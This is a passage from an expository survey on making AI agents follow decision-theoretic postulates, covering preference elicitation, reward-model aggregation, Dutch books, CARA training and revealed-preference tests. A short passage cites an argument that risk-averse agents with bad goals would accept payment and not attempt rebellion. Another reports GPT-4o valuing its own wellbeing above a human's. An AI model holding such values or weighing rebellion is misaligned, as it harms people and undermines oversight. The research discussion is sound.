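Inconsistent people were harder to predict. Each person could show between zero and four Allais-type patterns in the first set of choices, and 75% showed at least one. With each additional pattern, the match rate was 4.1 points lower for prompts and 2.6 points lower for choices. The two methods did about equally well for people with no such patterns, so choices outperformed prompts mainly for those who departed most from expected utility. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. Someone who fits expected utility only has to convey a utility function, while someone who fits prospect theory also has to convey how they weight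 probabilities.

People were poor judges of which agent served them better. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. Most chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. But those who relied on their prompt expected it to do better, when on average it did worse, and those who relied on their choices correctly expected these to do better but greatly overestimated the difference. A designer therefore shouldn't leave this decision to users without showing them evidence. The agent could hold back a few of the user's choices, predict them by both methods, and report the results.

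Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and got similar results, except that prompts written by GPT-5.4 gave a match rate of only 71%, no better than the prompts people wrote themselves. GPT-5.4 reached 74% when it used Claude's prompts, so the weakness was in the prompts GPT-5.4 wrote.

The models also differed when the prompt and the choices pointed to different answers. Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49%. A user who writes "always take the safe option" but has often gambled could get different decisions from the two models, so the designer should specify which source takes priority.

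A match rate measures how well an agent predicts its user's choices, so an agent scores higher if it copies the user's mistakes. If the user takes €40 over a 45% chance of €100, an agent that corrects this choice by taking the gamble is marked wrong, even if the user asked for the correction. A low match rate could mean that the agent has misunderstood its user or that it is doing what the user wanted.

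Even by this standard, the fitted expected utility model did as well as Claude with the choices, although it cannot reproduce any of the Allais-type reversals. A version of prospect theory that can reproduce them gave similar results. With 13 choices per person, a designer therefore lost no measurable accuracy by insisting on a consistent model. This supports using the literal agent to forecast choices between similar lotteries, but the earlier table suggests that it will go wrong at very different probabilities.

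### Learning from many people's judgments

So far the contradictions have come from one person. Developers of language models combine many people's comparisons of responses, and these people contradict each other as well. In the standard method, a reward model learns to give each response a score r, on the assumption that a person prefers a to b with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. For two options it is the same as the noisy-choice model above, so it treats a disagreement between two people as if one person had answered carelessly.

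Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, ask which postulates a method for combining judgments should meet. They concentrate on two:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers a to b, the learned reward ranks a above b.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to express it, the method returns that ranking.

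They prove that the standard method violates both, and so do broad generalizations of it.

The second violation can occur with just five people and three options. Three people rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, so the majority ranking is A, B, C. If everyone compares every pair, A wins 6 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins 2. When each option has its own score, the Bradley–Terry model orders options by their number of wins, so it ranks B first. It predicts that people will prefer A to B about 42% of the time, although 60% of them do.

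A group might reasonably prefer this result as a compromise, because B is everyone's first or second choice, while two people put A last. The violation of Pareto optimality is harder to defend.

It arises because a reward model can't give every option its own score. It has to score options by their features, so that it can judge new ones. Suppose a company's booking agent scores tickets by adding a weight for each €100 saved and a weight for each hour saved. The staff compare three pairs of tickets:

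| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Save €400, or arrive 4 hours sooner | 80% choose to save money |
| Save €50, or arrive 1 hour sooner | The same 80% choose to save money |
| A ticket that is €10 cheaper and 6 minutes faster, or the dearer, slower one | 100% choose the cheaper, faster ticket |

These answers are reasonable. Most of the staff value an hour at less than €50, the rest value it at more than €100, and everyone prefers a ticket that is both cheaper and faster. But the best-fitting weights are about +0.04 for each €100 saved and −0.37 for each hour saved. The agent would therefore choose the more expensive, slower ticket in the third pair, even though everyone on the staff prefers the other one.

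The model fails because it assumes that everyone has the same tastes and that people make fewer errors when more is at stake. It predicts a much more lopsided vote on the first pair than on the second, where the amounts are smaller. Since the votes on the two pairs are equal, it fits the data better if the extra hour of travel counts as an advantage. The unanimous vote on the third pair has little effect on the fit because the differences there are small.

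The designer could forbid negative weights, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for. The best fit then gives time a weight of zero. The agent would no longer choose the slower, more expensive ticket, but it would refuse to pay €1 to save an hour, even though probably everyone on the staff would pay it.

Ge and colleagues propose a different method that satisfies both postulates. It considers only rankings that the reward model can express and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it gives first place to the option that beats the most others by majority vote, then fills the remaining places in the same way. For the five people above, the method produces the ranking A, B, C. A designer who prefers the compromise B could still require rankings to respect unanimous preferences, but choose among the remaining rankings by number of wins instead.

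## Making a language model follow the chosen rule

Once a designer has chosen a decision rule and estimated the user's tastes, a language model still has to apply the rule to those tastes. The simplest method is to write the rule into the prompt. Bini, Cong and colleagues found in 2026 that telling language models to decide rationally reduces their biases. But a later version of the product might leave the instruction out, and a model can misapply it even when it is there.

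Designers have three stronger methods. They can leave the choice to ordinary code, so that the language model only supplies the probabilities and utilities. They can correct inconsistent answers after the model has answered freely. Or they can train the model until it tends to follow the rule without being told to.

### Leaving the choice to ordinary code

With an external decision module, a booking agent works in four steps:

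1. The language model reads the user's request and the airlines' pages, then lists the tickets and the states that matter, such as a late first leg.
2. It estimates the probability of each state.
3. It assigns a utility to each outcome, or looks the utility up in a stored model of the user.
4. A short program computes the expected utility of each ticket and picks the highest.

In DeLLMa, a system from 2024, a language model lists possible states of the world, rates how likely they are and compares possible outcomes. A program then turns the comparisons into utilities and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

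Because step 4 is arithmetic, all choices the agent makes from one table of probabilities and utilities satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. A designer who prefers maxmin or Buchak's formula only has to rewrite that step. The user can also inspect the table and see why the agent bought a particular ticket.

This guarantee holds only within a single table. Suppose the connecting itinerary is again worth 0.8. On Monday the model gives the direct flight a utility of 0.9, so the program buys it. On Tuesday the model gives the same flight 0.75, so the program buys the connection. Each choice maximizes expected utility, but no single utility function fits both. The designer can prevent this by storing the user's utilities instead of asking the model for new ones each time.

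The program also can't account for a state that the model left out. If a strike gives the direct flight a 15% chance of cancellation, that flight is worth 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765, which is less than the connection's 0.8. A table that omits the strike still lists the direct flight at 0.9, so the program buys the wrong ticket even though its choices are perfectly consistent.

The probabilities a model reports may also differ from the ones behind its choices. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* studies models on diagnosis problems and gives testable conditions under which their reported probabilities can't be a rational agent's beliefs. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes experiments by Yamin and colleagues in which models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their decisions. An external module that uses the reported probabilities will then sometimes overrule the choice the model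 would have made. This helps if the model's choice was biased, but hurts if the choice reflected information missing from the reported probabilities.

Finally, every purchase has to go through the module. If the language model can call the payment tool directly, it can buy a ticket that the program never ranked.

### Dutch books against language models

The probabilities in step 2 have to be consistent with a single probability distribution. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that an opponent can make a Dutch book against the agent exactly when they aren't. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's stated probabilities but together guarantee it a loss.

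Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this theorem to test 15 models on stock prices. Each model received a stock's returns for the previous 60 trading days and estimated the probability that the next day's return would be in a given range. The ranges had boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations, which gave 14 events. The model answered each question in a separate session. A program searched for the bets with the highest guaranteed profit per dollar staked.

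In one especially bad case, the stated probabilities were 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. At the odds these probabilities imply, a trader can buy bets on the first two ranges and sell a bet on the third, with each bet paying a third of a dollar if it wins. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the trader keeps a third of the difference, or about 1.1 cents.

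The average guaranteed profit was 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores (the average squared error of their forecasts) ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, though a model can be coherent without being accurate.

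Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions they put to GPT-OSS-120B:

| Change | Effect on the guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| Adding questions about how two stocks will move together | Higher |
| Adding "I had coffee this morning, by the way" | Higher |
| Adding a user's uninformed guess of "around 70%" | Higher, among the largest increases |
| Telling the model to start from the share of past returns in each range | Much higher |
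| Giving the model those shares | Lower |
| Asking about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Averaging five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
| Asking about all 14 events in one question | Almost zero |

The model gave 95% of its answers identically all five times, so its errors were mostly not random and averaging helped little. The result for all 14 events is the most useful for an external module, since the designer can ask the model to estimate every state in a single question. The effect of small talk suggests that the designer should also keep the user's chat out of that question. The estimated odds of a delay shouldn't change because a traveller mentions feeling optimistic about the trip. These experiments cover one model and one kind of forecast, so a designer would have to repeat them for flights.

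### Correcting inconsistent answers

Andrews recounts that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, exploited language models' incoherent probabilities with Dutch books and their intransitive preferences with money pumps, then proposed removing these weaknesses by processing the models' outputs. This method doesn't need access to a model's weights, so a company can apply it to a model it rents from a supplier.

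The program that searches for Dutch books can also be used to repair incoherent probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the highest guaranteed profit equals the size of the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent, where size means the largest change to any one probability. In the example above, raising 0.4000 and 0.3833 by 0.0111 each and lowering 0.8167 by the same amount makes the first two sum to the third, at about 0.806.

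Other repairs can lead to different decisions. Suppose the agent can pay 80 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the stock stays between −1 and 1. If the designer trusts the third figure and adjusts the other two, the bet is worth 81.67 cents and the agent buys it. If the designer trusts the first two, the bet is worth 78.33 cents and the agent refuses. Both repairs remove the Dutch book, so coherence is no reason to prefer either.

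Preferences raise the same problem. The booking agent preferred Plus to Basic, Flex to Plus and Basic to Flex, and a program can remove this cycle by reversing any one of the three comparisons. Reversing the first makes Basic the best fare, reversing the second makes it Plus, and reversing the third makes it Flex. The program's choice of ticket is therefore arbitrary unless it has further information, such as what the user would pay for legroom.

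After a repair, nobody can make a Dutch book or a money pump from the corrected answers, provided the repair program was given the correct relationships between them. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) reports that ChatGPT was open to Dutch books because it failed to recognize that different sentences meant the same thing. A repair program has the same difficulty with free text. It will leave a 30% chance that "the train is late" and an 80% chance that "the train is on time" uncorrected unless its input specifies that these are opposites.

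The program also needs access to all the answers together, because Monday's corrected probabilities and Tuesday's can each be coherent and still contradict each other. A trader could then guarantee a profit by placing half the bets on each day. If nothing relevant has happened in between, the designer can store Monday's probabilities and reuse them. An agent that does this for all its probabilities and preferences more or less has an external decision module.

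### Constant absolute risk aversion as a training target

External code and repairs both need an explicit list of options. An agent that drafts a contract or negotiates by email takes many small risks that never appear on such a list, which is the main reason to try training the model itself to follow the rule.

Researchers have used constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) as a test case, because it reduces an attitude to risk to one number, α. The utility of gaining x dollars is

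u(x) = −e^(−αx).

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent considers exactly as good. For a gamble X it is

CE(X) = −(1/α) × ln(E[e^(−αX)]),

where E stands for the probability-weighted average. With α = 0.01, a coin flip for $100 gives an average of 0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.684. The certainty equivalent is −100 × ln(0.684), or about $38. The agent takes a sure $39 over the flip, but takes the flip over a sure $37.

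The agent's wealth does not affect this comparison. If the agent already has w dollars, every term in the average is multiplied by e^(−αw), which adds w to both the certainty equivalent of the flip and the value of the sure amount. A trainer can therefore grade a CARA agent's answers without knowing what the agent owns or expects to receive. By contrast, an agent whose utility is the square root of its wealth values the flip at $25 if it has nothing and at $49.94 if it has $10,000.

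CARA utility also has a ceiling, because −e^(−αx) never rises above zero. This has drastic effects on long shots, as four gambles show:

| Gamble | Average payout | Certainty equivalent at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100 | $50 | $38 |
| 75% chance of $600 | $450 | $138 |
| 95% chance of $2,000 | $1,900 | $300 |
| 10% chance of $100,000 | $10,000 | $10.54 |

Raising the last prize to a billion dollars would leave its certainty equivalent at $10.54.

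The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill (2026) argue that it is desirable for AI agents to be risk-averse about their own resources, because an agent with bad goals would then accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion. A risk-neutral agent would demand far more, since even a small chance of seizing vast resources has a high average payoff.

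The same α would usually be a terrible choice for a delegated agent, because few users would want their agent to give up a 10% chance of $100,000 in exchange for $11. The training experiments matter because they test whether a designer can install a precisely specified rule at all.

### Training on examples

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods of making models follow CARA. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked answers. In direct preference optimization, it sees two answers to each question and learns to make the better one more likely relative to the other. Activation steering leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a fixed set of numbers to its internal activations as it runs. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one version, in which these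 numbers are the activations for words about risk minus those for words about safety.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether caution learned at low stakes carries over to enormous ones, and found that with supervised fine-tuning it partially does. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) measured accuracy on new questions for six utility functions. Preference optimization was more accurate overall than supervised fine-tuning, for which CARA was among the harder targets. The method that is most accurate on new questions may not transfer best to higher stakes, so a designer should test for the kind of change the agent will meet in use.

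Users also differ in their attitudes to risk, and training a separate model for each attitude would be expensive. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) examines using one model that takes the desired risk level as an input. The paper tests this model at several risk levels, including levels not seen in training, and compares it with collections of fixed-level models, among other baselines.

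A model can score well on high-stakes questions without having learned the chosen rule. One question from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark gives the agent $70,000 and two options. The first has an 86% chance of gaining $28,000, and the second has a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. In both, the agent otherwise loses everything. The CARA agent picks the first option, although the second is worth far more on average. Its certainty equivalents for the two options are about −$69,803 and −$69,849, so the gains have almost no influence, and the answer depends only on which option has the smaller chance of ruin. A model that had learned only to avoid ruin would also get this question right. The benchmark therefore includes a separate set of questions to catch agents that are too cautious.

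### Training on a written character

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) replaced worked answers with a "constitution" describing the agent they wanted. It consists of 8 to 13 first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", along with the CARA formula and the value α = 0.01. They wrote twelve versions and used each to train two sizes of Qwen and two of Gemma, ranging from 9 to 31 billion parameters.

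The training works by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher:

1. The student answers an open-ended question about a risky decision, such as how to divide a research budget.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model with the constitution in its prompt, computes how probable it would have made each word of that answer.
3. Training shifts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
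4. After 500 rounds, the researchers test the student without the constitution.

The 960 training questions covered 16 subjects, including personal finance and charity. None of them used the benchmark's format, a two-option menu with numerical probabilities. For comparison, Dhoot and colleagues also trained models on questions in that format, using three of Zhang and colleagues' recipes: supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization, and a variant of supervised fine-tuning that includes questions with tied answers.

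The character-trained models were competitive with these baselines on the benchmark. Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format in four tests to find out what each model had learned. They hid the decision inside a longer task, required the model to act through a software tool, replaced the numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", or removed the menu and let the model divide a budget freely. A fifth test used gambles close to the point where a CARA agent is indifferent.

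Averaged over the first four changes, the two best students, one on each Qwen model, chose the CARA option at rates of 0.90 and 0.95, compared with 0.46 to 0.57 for the baselines. Both also outperformed their own teachers. Without a menu, the baselines often answered in the template from their training and put the whole budget into the gamble. This is strong evidence that the baselines had learned how to answer menus more than an attitude to risk.

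The result is less general than it appears from those figures. Each figure is for the best of twelve students, which somewhat favours the new method. On the two Gemma models, the baselines did at least as well as the best student on the changed formats. On the benchmark's ordinary questions, though, the Gemma students roughly matched their teachers, while the average Qwen student improved much less. A designer can't assume that a method that works on one model will work on another.

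The larger Gemma model also failed. It answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question near the point of indifference. An agent like this might choose a sure $30 over the coin flip for $100. The model had learned to be cautious, but not to the degree that α = 0.01 requires, and this kind of failure matters for any rule with a number in it.

Dhoot and colleagues found that statements about what the agent is ("I am risk-averse") worked better on all four models than instructions for particular situations ("When a route to far greater resources appears…"). Adding worked examples usually made the results worse, especially on Gemma. The amount of training mattered more than most of these details, and the Gemma models hardly changed until they had trained on about two million tokens (word fragments).

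The constitution also limited the agent's caution to its own resources and required it to follow a user's preferences when spending the user's money. The students showed less CARA behaviour when the money belonged to a user. The benchmark scores this as weaker transfer, but the students may partly have been following the constitution. A company training a delegated agent would need a test that distinguishes these two explanations, for example one that states the user's attitude to risk in each question and checks whether the agent follows it.

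Training on one attitude can change others. All four models became more inclined to prefer myopic reward, a smaller reward now over a larger one later. Scores on a general knowledge test barely moved, and most other dispositions changed less or in different directions on different models. If the myopic preference carried over to users' money, a booking agent might accept a guaranteed €100 refund today over a guaranteed €150 in a month. A designer who tested only for risk aversion would miss this change, because CARA doesn't constrain preferences about delay.

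### Training a model to revise its beliefs

A decision rule also needs up-to-date probabilities, and Bayes' rule specifies how evidence should change them. Suppose a booking agent thinks a new user is equally likely to be in a hurry or thrifty. Hurried users pick the faster of two tickets 80% of the time, and thrifty users 30% of the time. If the user picks the faster ticket, the probability that the user is in a hurry becomes

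(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73.

A second fast choice raises it to about 0.88. An agent that stayed at 0.5 would keep offering unsuitable tickets, and one that jumped to 1 after a single purchase would stop offering cheap tickets.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) found in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* that language models failed to apply Bayes' rule correctly. According to Andrews, training the models on the predictions of a separate Bayesian model improved performance dramatically, and the gains carried over to new tasks. Training on these predictions has an advantage over training on correct answers because the predictions include how much confidence each amount of evidence supports. In the example, the correct answer is that the user is or isn't in a hurry, but after one purchase a good agent should be only 73% sure.

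Bayesian updating also requires an agent's current estimate to equal the average of its possible next estimates, weighted by their probabilities. A designer can check this without knowing the truth. Before the user's first choice, the agent's estimate is 0.5. It assigns probability 0.55 to a fast choice, which would move the estimate to 0.73, and 0.45 to a slow one, which would move it to 0.22. The weighted average is 0.5, as required. If an agent expects its estimate to rise on average, it should have raised the estimate already. Kim and colleagues (2026), whose work Andrews also describes, found that language models violate a condition of this kind, and they reduced the violations by training models to be consistent with themselves.

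Other kinds of training have also made stated probabilities more coherent. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained small models on texts the models generated themselves, and the models' degrees of belief gradually became coherent. Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for forecasting real events accurately. They did not train it for consistency, but they found fewer opportunities to make a guaranteed profit by betting against it. Andrews proposes penalizing violations directly during training, with penalties derived from representation theorems.

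### Why a high score is not a postulate

These experiments show that training can make a model choose more like a given rule. They measure how often the model's choices match the rule on a sample of questions, whereas a postulate applies to every set of options the agent could face.

The gap is large even for a good score. Suppose a trained agent ranks 100 tickets by comparing them in pairs, and each comparison independently has a 5% chance of going the wrong way. Three tickets form a cycle if the agent reverses only the comparison between the best and the worst, or reverses both of the others and not that one. The chance of this is

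0.05 × 0.95² + 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.0475.

There are 161,700 ways to pick three tickets out of 100, so the agent's preferences would contain about 7,700 cycles. Real errors probably occur mostly between tickets of nearly equal value, so each one costs the agent less money, but a trader needs only one cycle to start a money pump.

More testing reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. If a model makes no errors on 200 randomly chosen questions, its true error rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence. Traders don't choose their offers at random, and they can keep trying until they find an error.

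Later training may also undo what earlier training achieved. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Most satisfied transitivity, and violations appeared only in versions further trained to chat or follow instructions. This is a good reason to repeat the tests after every update, although the comparison doesn't identify what caused the violations.

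A designer who needs transitivity or independence to hold without exception should store the user's utilities, let code make the final choice, and give only that code permission to spend money. Training the model is still useful for the parts of the job that the code doesn't handle, such as deciding which tickets to look for, which risks to list, and when a delay is serious enough to wake the user.

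## Testing whether an agent satisfies the postulates

A tester can ask about only some of the choices that a postulate covers, so a perfect score never proves that an agent satisfies it. For continuity, a finite test can't even prove a violation, because the tester would have to rule out every possible mixture of two lotteries.

Andrews proposes testing language models with theorems that economists developed for finite data. Savage's theorem assumes a ranking of every possible act, which nobody can observe. The finite theorems give conditions that a list of answers meets exactly when some utility function, some set of probabilities, or both could have produced it. If an agent's answers meet the conditions, no other test of those answers can show that the agent is irrational in this sense. Most benchmarks don't offer this guarantee. For example, an agent could pass every test of whether its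 probabilities for an event and its complement add up to one, and still rate "rain or snow" as less likely than rain.

These tests also don't require a list of correct answers. A program can generate the questions, put each one to the agent in a fresh session, and check the replies against each other.

### Probabilities: the Dutch book program

Suppose an agent states probabilities p₁ to pₙ for n events. A trader chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, which is negative if the trader bets against it. If the world turns out to be in state j, the trader's profit is

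b₁ × (I₁ⱼ − p₁) + b₂ × (I₂ⱼ − p₂) + … + bₙ × (Iₙⱼ − pₙ),

where Iᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in state j and 0 if it doesn't. A linear program finds the stakes that make the trader's lowest profit across all states as high as possible, with the sizes of the stakes adding up to at most 1. This is the guaranteed profit that Andrews and Sarkar measured on stock forecasts, and it is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

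For example, suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. The best stakes are −0.5 on each, so the trader sells the agent two bets. The first costs 30 cents and returns 50 cents if it rains, and the second costs 25 cents and returns 50 cents if it doesn't. The agent pays 55 cents and gets 50 cents back whatever the weather, so its sure loss is 0.05 per unit staked.

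### Purchases: GARP and the efficiency index

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) tests purchases at varying prices. If an agent buys basket of goods A when it could have afforded basket B, then A is revealed preferred to B. If A is revealed preferred to B and B to C, then A is also revealed preferred to C. GARP requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, then A was not cheaper than B when the agent bought B.

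An office agent that spends €10 a week on coffee and tea could violate this in two weeks:

| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Agent buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | €1 | €2 | 5 packs of tea | €5 |
| Week 2 | €2 | €1 | 5 packs of coffee | €5 |

In week 1 the agent could have had the coffee and €5 left over, so it seems to prefer the tea. In week 2 it could have had the tea and €5 left over, so it seems to prefer the coffee.

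Afriat's theorem establishes that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function that increases with the amount of each good explains all of them. A program can check this by looking for a utility number u for each basket and a positive number λ for each week, roughly the value of an extra euro. For any two weeks s and t, they must satisfy

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of basket s at week t's prices − cost of basket t at week t's prices).

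For the office agent, this gives u₂ − u₁ ≤ −5λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −5λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −5(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

GARP either holds or fails, so economists often report the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI) as well. To compute it, a tester counts a basket as revealed preferred only to baskets that cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent. The index is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear. The office agent's two comparisons both no longer count once e falls below 0.5, so it scores 0.5. According to *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (2023), a person with a score of e chooses as if they had only that fraction of their actual income.

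### Portfolios: the Echenique–Saito condition

An agent can have coherent probabilities and consistent purchases but fail to combine beliefs and tastes properly. The economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found a condition that tests beliefs and tastes together. The tester gives the agent a budget to spend on claims, each of which pays €1 in one state of the world and nothing in the others, and repeats this at different prices.

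The tester then lists pairs of payoffs from the agent's portfolios, with the larger payoff of each pair on the left. Each state and each round must appear on the left as often as on the right. For each pair, the tester divides the price of the left-hand claim by the price of the right-hand one, then multiplies these ratios together. The product must not exceed 1 for any such list, which means that the agent must not hold more of the more expensive claims once beliefs and budgets cancel out.

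Here is a small case with two rounds:

| | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | €0.60 | €0.30 | 20 | 10 |
| Round 2 | €0.45 | €0.45 | 40 | 60 |

In round 1, rain claims cost twice as much as dry ones and the agent still bought more of them. A risk-averse or risk-neutral agent would do this only if it thought rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. In round 2, the prices were equal and the agent bought more dry claims, so it must have thought dry weather at least as likely as rain, and no single belief fits both rounds. The choices violate the condition because (0.60/0.30) × (0.45/0.45) = 2, which is more than 1.

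These purchases satisfy GARP, because the second portfolio pays more in both states and the agent couldn't have afforded it in round 1. A tester who used only GARP would miss the contradiction.

Andrews also defines a score, E, for this test. A pair counts only if the larger payoff is still larger after it is multiplied by e, and E is the highest e at which the data pass. In the example, 40/60 is the larger of the two ratios, so E is about 0.67. If the agent had bought 41 dry claims instead of 60, E would be 40/41, or 0.98. An earlier index by Echenique and colleagues would be the same in both cases, because it depends only on which payoffs are larger.

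The condition assumes that money is worth the same in every state and that the agent isn't averse to unknown odds. Finite-data tests exist for weaker sets of postulates that drop one of these assumptions, so a designer who has deliberately dropped a postulate should use one of those. Andrews found no published use of the Echenique–Saito test on language models.

### Problems with the efficiency index

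The CCEI can give a perfect score to purchases that violate GARP. Suppose coffee and tea both cost €1 a pack and the agent buys 10 packs of tea. The price of coffee then rises to €2, and the agent buys 10 packs of coffee for €20, although 10 packs of tea would still have cost €10. These purchases violate GARP, but the first comparison is between baskets of exactly equal cost, so it no longer counts for any e below 1 and the index is 1. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids the problem if the agent spends its whole budget, because exact ties then have probability zero.

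*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) describes the index as the largest share of its budget that the agent wastes in any single period. An agent that wastes half its budget in one period out of a hundred can therefore score as badly as one that wastes half in every period.

Economists also disagree about how to interpret the number. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) is the main critique of the usual interpretations. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) replies with a cost interpretation, in which a score of 0.9 means that some utility function explains the purchases if the agent sometimes pays up to about 10% more than it needed to for the same satisfaction. This interpretation is useful for delegated agents because users would complain about overpaying.

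Other indices measure how much money a trader could extract from the agent. They are positive exactly when GARP fails, but they can jump after a tiny change in what the agent buys.

### Using the scores as training penalties

Andrews proposes training with the guaranteed Dutch book profit, 1 − CCEI and 1 − E as penalties, which all measure how far an agent is from consistency. A program would generate choice problems, collect the model's answers and compute the penalty, and the trainer would adjust the model to reduce it. A second model could look for problems that produce large violations. A small change in the model's probabilities, or in allocations that include some of everything, changes the penalties only slightly, so training can reward partial progress.

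Andrews proposes this method but does not run it, and nobody has yet shown that it works. The nearest evidence comes from Aguiar and Kashaev, who found that training a forecasting model on artificial purchases that satisfy GARP improved its predictions of consumers' choices. They did not use a penalty, though.

A penalty would also need to be combined with training on what users want, since consistent purchases can still be the wrong ones.

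### Early tests of language models

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-3.5's choices satisfied GARP. The model divided budgets between two options in each of four areas. The researchers ran the tasks in each area 100 times and gave people similar tasks.

| Area | GPT runs with no violation | GPT's average CCEI | People's average CCEI |
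|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95 of 100 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Time | 89 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| Sharing with others | 81 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.967 |
| Food | 92 of 100 | 0.999 | 0.963 |

A test like this is of little use if almost any behaviour passes. The researchers therefore simulated subjects who chose at random, and 99.9% of them violated GARP. However, the tasks were simple, with only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so the high scores may not carry over to an agent that buys dozens of products.

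*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) took a broader approach, listing 64 elements of rational decision making, from arithmetic to game theory, and testing 14 models on multiple-choice questions graded by difficulty. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters did not reliably beat random guessing. GPT-4 Turbo did best, but even its accuracy fell to chance at the highest difficulty levels. Where the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms left the answer open, the researchers generally marked the risk-neutral answer as correct. A designer who wants an agent to share a cautious user's attitude to risk would have to change those answers before using the test.

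### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. A fitted utility function also predicted choices more accurately for larger models than for smaller ones, and the larger models came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility.

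The same fitted utilities show why consistency is not enough. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether such preferences hold up when the outcomes vary. They took outcomes from that study and wrote a "ladder" for each, made up of seven versions ordered from least to most desirable. A ladder about religious freedom, for instance, might run from a minority that may worship only at home to one that may worship and teach anywhere. They removed ladders that another model could not put in the intended order, which left 100.

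Each model then compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A model that prefers one version to an unrelated statement should also prefer any better version to that statement. The test of strict monotonicity therefore requires that the share of wins never fall from one version to the next better one.

Compared with each other directly, the models preferred the better version 97.3% of the time on average. But only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences passed the monotonicity test. Six models took it both with and without time to reason:

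| Model | Sequences passed without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models. Tak and colleagues likewise found fewer violations of the expected-utility axioms when models reasoned for longer. Size mattered less, since GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini in both columns. The subject also made a large difference. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the sequences about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom.

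These percentages overstate the incoherence because a fall in the share of wins from 90% to 80% fails the test, even though the model usually prefers the ladder's statement in both cases and its majority choices contain no cycle. They also understate it, because a sequence in which the share never changes passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score but also the flattest curves, so some of its passes may come from comparisons in which the version made no difference. A designer should look for falls that cross 50%, because those reverse the model's majority choice.

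### Do stated beliefs explain choices?

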